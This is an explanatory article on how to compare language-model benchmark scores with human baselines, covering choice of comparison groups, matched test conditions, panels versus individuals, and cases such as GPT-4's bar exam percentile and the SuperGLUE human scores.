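# Comparing AI-Generated and AI-Assisted Text with Human Baselines

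## What a human baseline is and why a score needs one

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, under stated conditions. Researchers collect human baselines to judge how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does the same task. Many of these systems are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a request. A language model can answer an exam question, summarise a court file or draft a letter of complaint, either alone or with a person who directs and edits it. In both cases, people will want to know how the result compares with unaided human writing.

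Most testing of language models relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Each question or task is an item, and the answers that count as correct make up the answer key. In GSM8K, the items are grade-school math word problems, the model gives a short answer to each, and the score is the share of answers that match the key exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish the task and the scoring rule from the phenomenon they are meant to measure, in this case "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A human baseline on GSM8K records how a particular group of people did on those word problems under that scoring rule. Any conclusion about reasoning in general needs a further argument.

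### Reading a score

Suppose an insurance company tests a model on 200 customer letters. The model must pick which of four departments should handle each letter, and it gets 170 right, or 85%. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the model is clearly better than chance, but whether 85% is good depends on how well people do on the same letters. If experienced staff get 97% right, they make 6 mistakes to the model's 30. If the letters are so unclear that staff get only 72% right, they make 56 mistakes and the model is well ahead. If staff get 86% right, the difference is two letters, which could easily be due to luck.

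Error rates invite a different mistake, because readers tend to compare them with zero. Say the same company has a model that summarises claims, and 5% of its summaries contain a factual error. At 1,000 claims a month that is 50 faulty summaries, which sounds alarming. But without the model the company would have staff write the summaries, and staff make errors too. If 8% of their summaries are faulty, switching to the model removes 30 bad summaries a month, and if 2% are faulty, switching adds 30. Perfection would be the right comparison only if the company could actually get perfect summaries from someone. (Counting errors assumes they are about equally bad. Fifty invented injuries would be worse than eighty misspelt names.)

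Low scores also need a human baseline. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends human baselines as a way to tell whether scoring 10% is a strong or a poor performance. It adds that the baseline should be statistically robust, since a score is still hard to interpret against an unreliable human figure.

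In June 2025, Google DeepMind published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that included results from six tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers run these tests to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models. Without a human baseline, readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it was now as good as a specialist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

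Reed and his co-authors point out a flaw even in that repaired comparison. On the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct answer, while the model had to choose only one, which is much easier. As a rough indication of the difference, OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on an early choose-one version of the test and 44% on the harder version. The model's standing against virologists is therefore less certain than it looks on the chart.

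### Three claims that need different comparisons

People use results like these to support at least three claims, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

The simplest claim is that a model working alone matches people. Testing it requires scoring the model and people on the same items, marked the same way. The claim is one of parity if the evaluator decided in advance how small the gap between the scores must be to count as a match.

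A second claim is that people do better with a model than without one. Scoring the model alone can't settle this, because people may ignore good suggestions or accept bad ones. The NAAIMES network uses the term "human uplift studies" for experiments that compare people who have the model with people who have a "status quo" tool, such as an internet search. It treats these studies as a separate method from automated benchmark testing.

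The third claim is that a model's text is good enough to replace present practice. It requires a comparison with whatever the organisation does now, which is seldom one person working unaided. Suppose that at the insurance company, 92% of summaries are free of errors when staff write them alone, 94% when staff write them with the model's help, and 95% when the model writes them alone. An experiment would need all three groups to show both that the model does better than the staff and that it helps them. But if the company already has a second person check every summary, and 98% are free of errors when filed, replacing that process with the model alone would lead to more summaries with errors. Conversely, a charity that has no time to summarise its case files might gain from a model that falls short of a trained caseworker, provided that a flawed summary does less harm than none.

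Different people rely on different claims. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers for *BetterBench* and described what each group wants from benchmark results. Model developers want to win customers and show that their systems perform well. Businesses want to choose a model for a particular job. Researchers look for weaknesses to work on, and regulators and standard-setting bodies want to check that a model complies with their rules. An employer deciding whether to hand work to a model usually needs evidence for the third claim, but a developer's benchmark table provides evidence for the first at best.

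In safety evaluations, the human baseline often determines the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which people with only an undergraduate science degree score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluators agree beforehand that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work, and that a model scoring above 60% needs more testing. An inaccurate baseline could therefore lead to the wrong safety conclusion.

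### How often the human figure is missing

Human baselines are often missing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 32.4% of the articles compared results with a human baseline. The exact percentage is uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same articles, their agreement across all the review's questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, miscoding could not plausibly change the finding that most of the articles lacked a human baseline.

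A newer audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined the papers behind 101 benchmarks for vision-language models to see how well researchers describe any human baselines they publish. These models answer questions about images, and reporting may be better or worse for text-only benchmarks.

- 49 of the papers gave a human baseline and 52 did not.
- 47 stated the human accuracy as a number.
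- 28 reported a human score without saying how many people took part.
- One mentioned a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation. The original studies may have been well run, but readers can't tell from the papers.

They also measured how much the undescribed details can matter, by having 120 people answer 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions. When participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first human score and 6 beat the second, so a headline could accurately have said that either 13 or 6 models outperform people. A text baseline also depends on how long people had and what they could look up, and a reader needs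 to know both to interpret a comparison with it. The 14-point difference itself does not carry over to text, because people normally have far longer than 80 milliseconds to read.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Two sets of criteria are meant to close this gap, one for people who build benchmarks and one for companies that report results on them.

Reuel and colleagues wrote 46 criteria for a good benchmark and applied them to 24 existing ones. One criterion covers human performance. A benchmark gets 15 points if its makers state the human score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. It gets 10 for a score with no explanation, 5 for a passing mention and 0 for no mention. The criterion doesn't apply if people cannot do the task at all. This gives makers only a weak incentive to report a human baseline, because the design rating is a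 plain average over 14 criteria. Leaving the baseline out lowers the rating by at most 15/14, or about 1.1 points, so a benchmark without one could still average 13.9 out of 15, and the framework counts 10 as reasonably good.

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is more demanding. It has 28 criteria for what AI developers should disclose when they report chemical and biological benchmark tests, and five of them concern baselines. A report receives a full point, half a point or no points for each criterion.

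| | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| **With a human baseline** | | |
| The people | How many took part and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Their scores | Summary figures for human performance | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing those figures, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | What motivated them to do well, and time actually spent on a typical question |
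| **Without one** | | |
| The reason | A brief justification | Supporting detail, such as the estimated cost |
| The alternative | Some other point of comparison | Why it is a valid one, and its main uncertainties |

The developer's own report must include all of this, even if someone else ran the baseline study and published it elsewhere. The Gemini omission would have violated this rule.

STREAM accepts two main reasons for having no baseline: collecting it would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or it would be uninformative because the task is trivially easy for people or weaker models already score far above experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect when weaker models already outscore experts and developers compare each new model only with the one before. Every model then looks like a small step from its predecessor, while the absolute level rises unnoticed. They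 suggest that developers could instead ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them.

The standard awards points only for disclosure, so a developer could earn all of them by honestly describing a badly run baseline study. Readers would at least be able to see what was wrong with it.

### Overstatement and understatement

A badly made comparison can overstate or understate a model's ability relative to people.

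Write *M* for the score the model would get if evaluators tested it properly, and *H* for the score that the relevant people would get under fair conditions. The true gap is *M* − *H*. What the evaluator has is two measured scores, *m* and *h*, so the error in the comparison is

(*m* − *h*) − (*M* − *H*).

A positive error overstates the model's ability relative to people, and a negative error understates it. Suppose the model's true score is 85% and people's is 90%, so the model is 5 points behind. If the evaluator recruits hurried volunteers who have no reason to try, and they score 75%, the model appears to be 10 points ahead, an overstatement of 15 points. If the evaluator tests the people well but gives the model a confusing prompt, and it scores 70%, the model appears to be 20 points behind, an understatement of 15 points. The second mistake is in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools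 and computing effort evaluators use to bring out what a model can do.

Overstating an AI system's ability relative to people can lead a company to replace good staff with a worse system, and understating it can lead the company to turn down a useful one. In safety testing, understatement may hide a dangerous ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that overstatement is also a problem there, because people who had too little time or incentive can produce an artificially low baseline, which exaggerates the risk.

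The two errors can also cancel out. An evaluator who makes both will measure 70% for the model and 75% for people, and will report the correct 5-point gap from two wrong numbers. If a colleague then reruns the human study properly but leaves the prompt alone, the reported gap grows to 20 points, so fixing only one error makes the comparison less accurate.

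## Choosing the people to compare with

A model that answers 70% of tax law questions correctly probably does better than most adults and worse than most tax advisers. Even when evaluators test everyone fairly, their choice of people can determine whether the model looks better or worse than "humans".

### Matching the group to the claim

Suppose the insurance company wants to compare a model's claim summaries with summaries written by people. It could recruit writers from at least four groups, and the model outperforming each group would show something different.

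| People tested | What beating them supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of adults | The model does the task better than most of the public would | Whether it matches anyone who does the task for a living |
| Non-specialists with some training | It could take over work that now goes to temporary staff or student assistants | Whether it can handle work that needs professional judgement |
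| Working professionals | It is as good as the people who normally do the job | Whether it matches the specialists who get the hardest cases |
| The best people in the field | It has reached the top of human performance | Whether it holds up on work unlike the test |

The company overstates the model's ability if it tests members of the public and announces that the model beats claims staff. It would also be wrong to conclude that the model is useless after testing only the company's best claims handler, because a model can lose to that handler and still write better summaries than most of the department.

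Evaluators also need to check that the people belong to the group they are supposed to represent. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) examined whether a model could replace a student assistant in a linguistics project. The task was to read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" meant several people, one particular person, or anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt". Hartmann recruited seven university students who had done well in linguistics and two groups of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Only one of the crowdworker groups had listed "English language" as a skill.

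The self-declared experts got 68.5% right and the other crowdworkers 69.0%, so the label made no visible difference. The students got 80.8%, although with only seven of them their lead could be due to chance. The best model scored 94.5%. That is 26 points ahead of the "experts" from the website but only 14 ahead of the students, who were much closer to the assistants Hartmann had in mind. (All 73 participants were women aged 20 to 27, because earlier research suggested they would be most at home with newer uses of the word. None of these averages describes English speakers in general.)

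### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a standard comparison group for claims about human ability in general. The paper aims to track how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, which it links to having the full range of human cognitive abilities. It divides those abilities into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes testing people and systems on the same tasks for each one.

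Burnell and colleagues propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They want to capture a wide range of human ability, but they also want the results to apply to real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain by adulthood and through schooling.

They would then place the system by percentile, the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. A percentile can give a very different impression from a comparison with the mean. Suppose five people score 50, 85, 85, 90 and 90. The one low score pulls the mean down to 80, so a model that scores 82 is above average but outperforms only one of the five people.

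In this scheme, a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues add that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so such a result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

A model could reach the 99th percentile of adults on a job's tasks and still be worse than the people who do that job for a living. In a sample of 1,000 adults, the top 1% is ten people. If one adult in 500 does the job, the sample will contain about two such workers, and both could rank above the model.

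Burnell and colleagues also consider a stronger test, in which the system must equal or beat the best score in the sample. They point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best score depends partly on luck, and it tends to rise as more people take part. If 73 people of identical ability each answer 48 questions, with a 70% chance of getting any one right, the luckiest will typically score about 85%.

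The proposal suits broad claims about human cognition. The insurance company could not use it to decide whether to replace its claims staff. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile means little unless the reader knows who else took the test. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". News outlets and legal scholars repeated the claim. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the figure came from.

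The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. It carries 400 marks, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4's reported score was 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for written work.

The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez found a possible source in a draft paper by the people who had given GPT-4 the exam, where a footnote mentioned a percentile chart "generally available online". The most prominent such charts come from Illinois, which ran its own similar exam until 2019. In the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

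Most people who take the bar exam in February already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. Repeat takers tend to score lower, and the charts show a lower median in February (about 264) than in July (about 282). GPT-4's score was therefore about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median.

Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups.

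| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. The last two rows are Martínez's own estimates, and readers can check them. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so Martínez assumed the same average there, which gives 287.6 for the whole exam. He also assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and estimated their spread from the pass rate in New York. His percentile table implies a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 35 points. GPT-4's distance above the average first-timer is then

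(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations,

and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is 31 of every 100 first-timers. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, but 31 of those 62 had failed. Among the 69 who passed, it beat the other 31, or 45%. (The abstract puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile here. In Martínez's table that is the position of a score of 300, so 45th is the better figure for 298.)

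The estimates for the written half are less certain. The paper gives both 41st and 42nd percentile for first-timers, a trivial difference. For people who passed, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam, which he concedes is implausible. Some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice results, so GPT-4's true position among those who passed was probably a little above the 15th percentile. GPT-4's written score of 140 is also doubtful, because the lawyers who marked the essays reported no official marking guide or training in bar exam grading. The multiple-choice score is more reliable. When Martínez repeated that part of the test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, against 75.7% originally.

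GPT-4 still passed by 28 points. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first gave it the exam reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile. But the February group is hard to defend as a baseline, because most of its members were retaking an exam they had failed, and nobody wanted to know how GPT-4 compared with them. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends comparing it with first-time takers or, if the claim is about "an actual lawyer", with people who passed. Compared with those who passed, GPT-4 was slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on writing, which is closer to lawyers' daily work.

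A newer study gave people and models the same exam, so it didn't need percentile charts to compare them. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three essay questions in the style of the Thai bar exam to 42 law students and eight models. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from models. The students averaged 12.04 marks out of 30 and the models 13.12, both below the conventional pass mark of 15. The best student got 21 and the best model 20. Because the people were students, the result can't show how the models compare with practising Thai lawyers.

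### Which expert?

Professionals also differ a great deal, so an "expert baseline" can mean several things. For *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, nine working practitioners answered 40 questions. The worst got 25% right, the average was 45%, and the best got 67.5%. Of the 29 models tested on the same questions, 21 beat the average practitioner and 7 beat the best one.

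One could therefore report that most models outperform practitioners, or that most models fall short of the best human. With only 40 questions, neither count is very reliable. Six models beat the practitioners' average by more than chance would easily explain, and none beat the best practitioner by that much. The researchers claim only that leading models exceed the level of the practitioners on their panel, and make no claim about certified fault-detection specialists.

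*Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of summary figure can matter. The researchers collected accounts of difficult classroom situations from trainee teachers in Czechia. Five education experts and six models read 310 of these accounts and judged whether the teacher's response had led to long-term success, short-term success or failure. The abstract reports that the strongest models reached 58% and human experts 64%.

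The 64% is the score of the best of five experts, who ranged from 57.3% to 64.2%. The best model scored 58.0%, which is 6.2 points below the best expert and 0.7 points above the weakest. Štefánik and colleagues do not report the experts' mean, but given that range it must lie between 58.7% and 62.8%, so the best model was 0.7 to 4.8 points below the average expert. It could fairly be described as "slightly below the average expert" or "within the range of experts". The abstract's verdict, "short of human expertise", depends on treating the best of the five experts as the standard.

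The figures also conflict. Štefánik and colleagues report that 44.6% of the test cases were long-term successes. With the outcome shares they give, their breakdown of the best model's errors works out at about 53.5% accuracy. It gives 58.0% only if about 62% of the cases were long-term successes. In that case, someone who answered "long-term success" every time would have beaten the best model and at least the weaker experts. The comparison is also weak evidence of how today's strongest systems perform, because the study excluded commercial models and any with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

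McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard calls for developers to justify their choice of summary figure, so a best-expert score presented without comment would not meet it. But even an honestly reported mean can hide the fact that some predictions are more reliable than others. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts and models could predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time, while the models ranged from 14% to 26%. The experts could, however, tell which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% throughout. A laboratory deciding which experiments to skip might reasonably prefer an expert to a model with a higher average.

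Sehwag and colleagues recruited these experts separately from the ones who wrote the questions. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) instead got their human answers from the question writers. Their benchmark, *EuroExec*, has 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, each with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. For 33 questions, they asked the question's writer for an ideal answer, and two other experts judged it alongside six models' answers without knowing which was which. An answer counted as solving the problem if it covered at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general quality.

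By that measure, the human answers succeeded 92.4% of the time. The main results table lists this next to 56.9% for the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, but that figure covers all 413 questions. On the 33 questions that people also answered, Fable 5 succeeded 39.4% of the time, which widens the gap from 35.5 points to 53.

The people who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew which points would earn credit. Another experienced manager, seeing the question for the first time, might leave out several of those points and still give good advice. Even the wider gap therefore does not show that a typical executive would beat the model. Arnal and colleagues also do not report how much the human writers varied. Their result is good evidence that the models' answers fell well short of what the question writers had in mind. Comparing the models with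 working executives would require answers from executives who had never seen the checklists.

### One person or a panel

So far the comparison has been with individuals, but organisations often give important decisions to groups, which can do much better than their typical member.

Suppose five people each answer a question with two options, such as whether an insurance claim is valid. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's error makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

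- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- All five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four people are right. The three unrounded probabilities add up to 0.942, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. A model that scores 90% is 10 points above each member of the panel but about 4 points below the panel's majority vote.

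In practice, people often make the same mistakes because they have had similar training or misread the same wording. Suppose one question in ten misleads everyone. To average 80% overall, each person must then get 88.9% of the other questions right. The majority vote is right on 98.8% of those questions and wrong on all the misleading ones, so it scores 0.9 × 98.8%, or 89.0%, overall. The 90% model now narrowly beats the panel. Adding more people would barely help, because no panel could score above 90%. If all five people made exactly the same mistakes, the vote would be right 80% of the time, the same as each person.

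Hartmann's pronoun study shows signs of such shared errors. A majority vote among the students and self-declared experts was right on 86.2% of comments, compared with an average of about 70% for the individuals. At least eight people voted on each comment, so if their mistakes had been independent, the vote should have been right well over 90% of the time. Some comments were probably harder for everyone. The instructions also caused errors on others. They told people to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants marked them as generic, and a vote can't correct a misreading that most of the voters share.

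The best model scored 94.5%, beating that vote and every individual except one student, who scored 95.7%. That student had answered only some of the comments, and the best model scored 89.9% on those. However, picking the top scorer out of 73 people after the fact favors the humans in this comparison.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, give an example in which pooling reverses the result. They took 120 published management papers, reduced each to a short description of its research idea, and asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to guess which of four tiers of journal had published it. Guessing at random would give 25%. The average expert got 36.2% right, the best of 11 leading general-purpose models got 38.8%, and a majority vote of the experts got 41.6%. The model was better than a typical editor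 and worse than a group of them. (A small model that Gong and colleagues trained on past publication records reached 59.2% and beat both.)

The vote's accuracy is probably slightly overstated, because Gong and colleagues excluded tied ideas, which were presumably among the harder ones. Ties were likely because each idea had only about three expert ratings spread over four tiers. The best individual's score is an even worse guide, because although one expert got everything right, each expert had rated only eight ideas.

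The fair comparison depends on who makes the decision now. If a journal's editor, working alone, rejects most submissions, the 36.2% figure is the relevant one. If three reviewers vote on every submission, the model has to do better than their combined vote.

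## Testing people and models under fair conditions

Instructions, time limits and tools can all change a score, and people and models often get different ones. Burnell and colleagues propose giving both the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and access to external tools. Pay and the number of attempts also matter.

### Conditions to match or report

| Condition | A mismatch that favours the model | A mismatch that favours people |
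|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Evaluators refine the model's prompt over many trials but give people one vague paragraph | Only people can ask what a question means |
| Practice examples | The model has trained on thousands of similar items | Only people get feedback on practice items |
| Time | People must answer within seconds | People have days, and the model must answer at once without working anything out |
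| Tools | Only the model can run code or search the web | Only people can |
| Answer format | People must find every correct answer, and the model picks one | Only the model loses marks for a badly laid-out answer |
| Pay | People earn too little to try hard | People earn a bonus for accuracy, and the model runs on its cheapest setting |
| Attempts | The model gets credit if any of several answers is right | People can revise, and the model's first answer stands |

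Evaluators don't have to remove every mismatch between the conditions for people and models. If staff will always have a search engine and the model will run without one, testing them that way answers the practical question, as long as the report discloses the difference. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

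Tools can also change what a human baseline measures. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took its baseline from 420 paid fact-checkers, who could search the internet and consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. That is a reasonable baseline for how many people now work, but it can't show what people achieve unaided. If the AI tools helped the fact-checkers, a model will look weaker against them than against an unaided group.

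Computing effort is a model's closest equivalent of time. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The computing cost was close to $5,000 per puzzle, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Few human baselines have budgets that large, so readers need to know how much each side was allowed to spend.

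Giving a model more attempts than people get can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each item on one try, its tries are independent, and the evaluator counts an item as solved if any of five tries is right. The model's expected score is then 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A person who scores 80% with one try per item appears to be 19 points behind, but would be 20 points ahead if the model also had one try. Counting the best of five is fair only if the user can tell which answer is right, as a programmer can by running the code.

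Image-recognition benchmarks often give credit if the right label is among the system's top few choices. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) suggests asking people for a ranked list too. Differences in answer format have also made comparisons in this field misleading. A network limited to a fixed set of labels may call a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd next to a person's free description. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

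### The SuperGLUE baselines

SuperGLUE, published in 2019, is a set of ten tests of natural language understanding (NLU) in English. Its public leaderboard ranks systems alongside a human score, which several systems passed within a few years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced where the human scores came from. The best systems beat the human scores on six of the ten tasks. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

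| Task | Items people answered | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE: whether one statement follows from another | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: whether a word means the same in two sentences | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC: questions about a paragraph | All 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD: reading with common-sense knowledge | All 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

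People answered only 3% of the BoolQ items that the systems answered, the smallest share for any of the ten tasks. In three tasks, they answered every item. Declerck and colleagues call the different test sets the most glaring problem. But the 100 BoolQ items people answered were a random sample, so they favour neither side on average. The small sample mainly makes the human score less precise. People got 89 of the 100 items right, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is larger than the best system's lead of 3.4 points.

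Pay for human participants ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on six other tasks, and the MultiRC researchers did not report what they paid. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the systems' lead, because it gave people little reason to try hard. They did not test this, and the pattern across tasks only weakly supports it. Systems led on three of the six best-paid tasks and on three of the other four.

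The human scores also measure different things. On WiC, the 80% is an average over individuals, who ranged from 79% to 82%. Most of the other scores come from majority votes, usually of five people. Majority votes tend to be more accurate than the typical voter, so the systems had to beat a small panel on BoolQ but only a single person on WiC. Worker selection also raised the human scores, because on six tasks only workers who scored at or above the median in a practice round went on to the real test.

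Instructions and practice probably favoured the systems. The people who took WiC had no list of word senses to show them how finely to distinguish meanings. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen. One item asked whether "line" means the same in a sentence about a dead phone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line", and 14 people said no while 11 said yes. A system that trains on thousands of labelled examples can learn the benchmark's convention. ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored only 64.6% on WiC in 2023, although it also differed from the leading systems in other ways.

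SQuAD, a reading test that Declerck and colleagues also examined, added time pressure. In its first version, workers were advised to complete five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, for $9 an hour. The human baseline came from marking one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, so a good answer could lose marks because others had highlighted a slightly different phrase. The best system outscored the human baseline by 8.3 points.

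Declerck and colleagues conclude that these comparisons gave no real evidence of superhuman ability. They also say the flaws don't show that people were better, because nobody can tell from a badly run test what a well-run one would have found. Some of the flaws raised the human scores, so correcting all of them might have moved the result either way.

### Performance and competence

Unfair conditions can also hide a model's ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should make the same distinction, as psychologists do when they study infants and animals.

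Babies' behaviour can be a poor guide to what they know. They drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they had expected the objects to fall.

Once evaluators accept this distinction, they could excuse any failure by blaming the test. To guard against that, they can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more plausible that he lacked the ability itself.

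Firestone proposes three ways to remove obstacles when comparing people with machines:

- Give the machine human limits, such as the blurred input of a human eye.
- Give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of answers.
- Give each side different material that tests the same ability.

A fair test sometimes gives people and models different conditions. One study used small pieces of photographs chosen to suit human vision. People could recognise the objects until the pieces shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. A network's accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces. When another team used pieces chosen to suit the network, its accuracy collapsed too.

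Firestone's evidence comes mostly from image recognition, but the argument applies to text. A model that understands a contract may fail a test because it puts its answer in the wrong box. Evaluators can also expect too much of a model because they compare it with an inflated idea of human competence, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Evaluators should check how often people make an error before criticizing a model for it.

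### Do language models recognise grammatical sentences?

Results can depend heavily on how evaluators test for an ability, as a dispute about grammar shows. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked several language models directly whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with people's. They reported that the models tended to answer yes and often failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

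Hu and other researchers responded in 2024 with a different measurement, based on the probability a language model assigns to a string of words. Researchers can compare two sentences that differ only in their grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and see which one the model gives a higher probability. The model doesn't have to interpret a question or answer yes or no. On this measure, the models' judgements matched human intuitions across a range of constructions, according to a summary in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). Mitchell cites a separate 2024 paper by Hu and Frank that found the same split in fairly small models, whose probabilities showed the ability but whose explicit judgements were poor.

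Probability and grammar are different things, however, and the comparison works only within pairs. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities:

| | Grammatical version | Ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark / barks | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| The ornithologists yodel / yodels | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

In each row, the grammatical version is 100 times as likely as the ungrammatical one. But "The dogs barks" is 10,000 times as likely as "The ornithologists yodel", because dogs and barking come up far more often. So no probability cut-off would separate the two grammatical sentences from the two ungrammatical ones.

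*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Differences in the models' probabilities within pairs correlated with differences in people's judgements, but probability did poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that were not paired.

This supports the 2024 response's main point that a model can fail a direct question about grammar and still have learned much of it. But the two sides gave the models different tasks. People can judge a sentence on its own, but a model's raw probabilities are a poor way to tell whether a single sentence is grammatical. The direct answers matter to someone choosing a proofreading tool, since those are what a user will see. Sentence pairs are better for studying what a model has learned.

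### Methods from animal and infant research

Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow more from people who study animals and infants. People in those fields can't rely on their subjects to report what they understand, so they have had to become good at ruling out other explanations. Mitchell's principles include running control experiments, varying the test items, looking for the mechanism behind a result and analysing errors.

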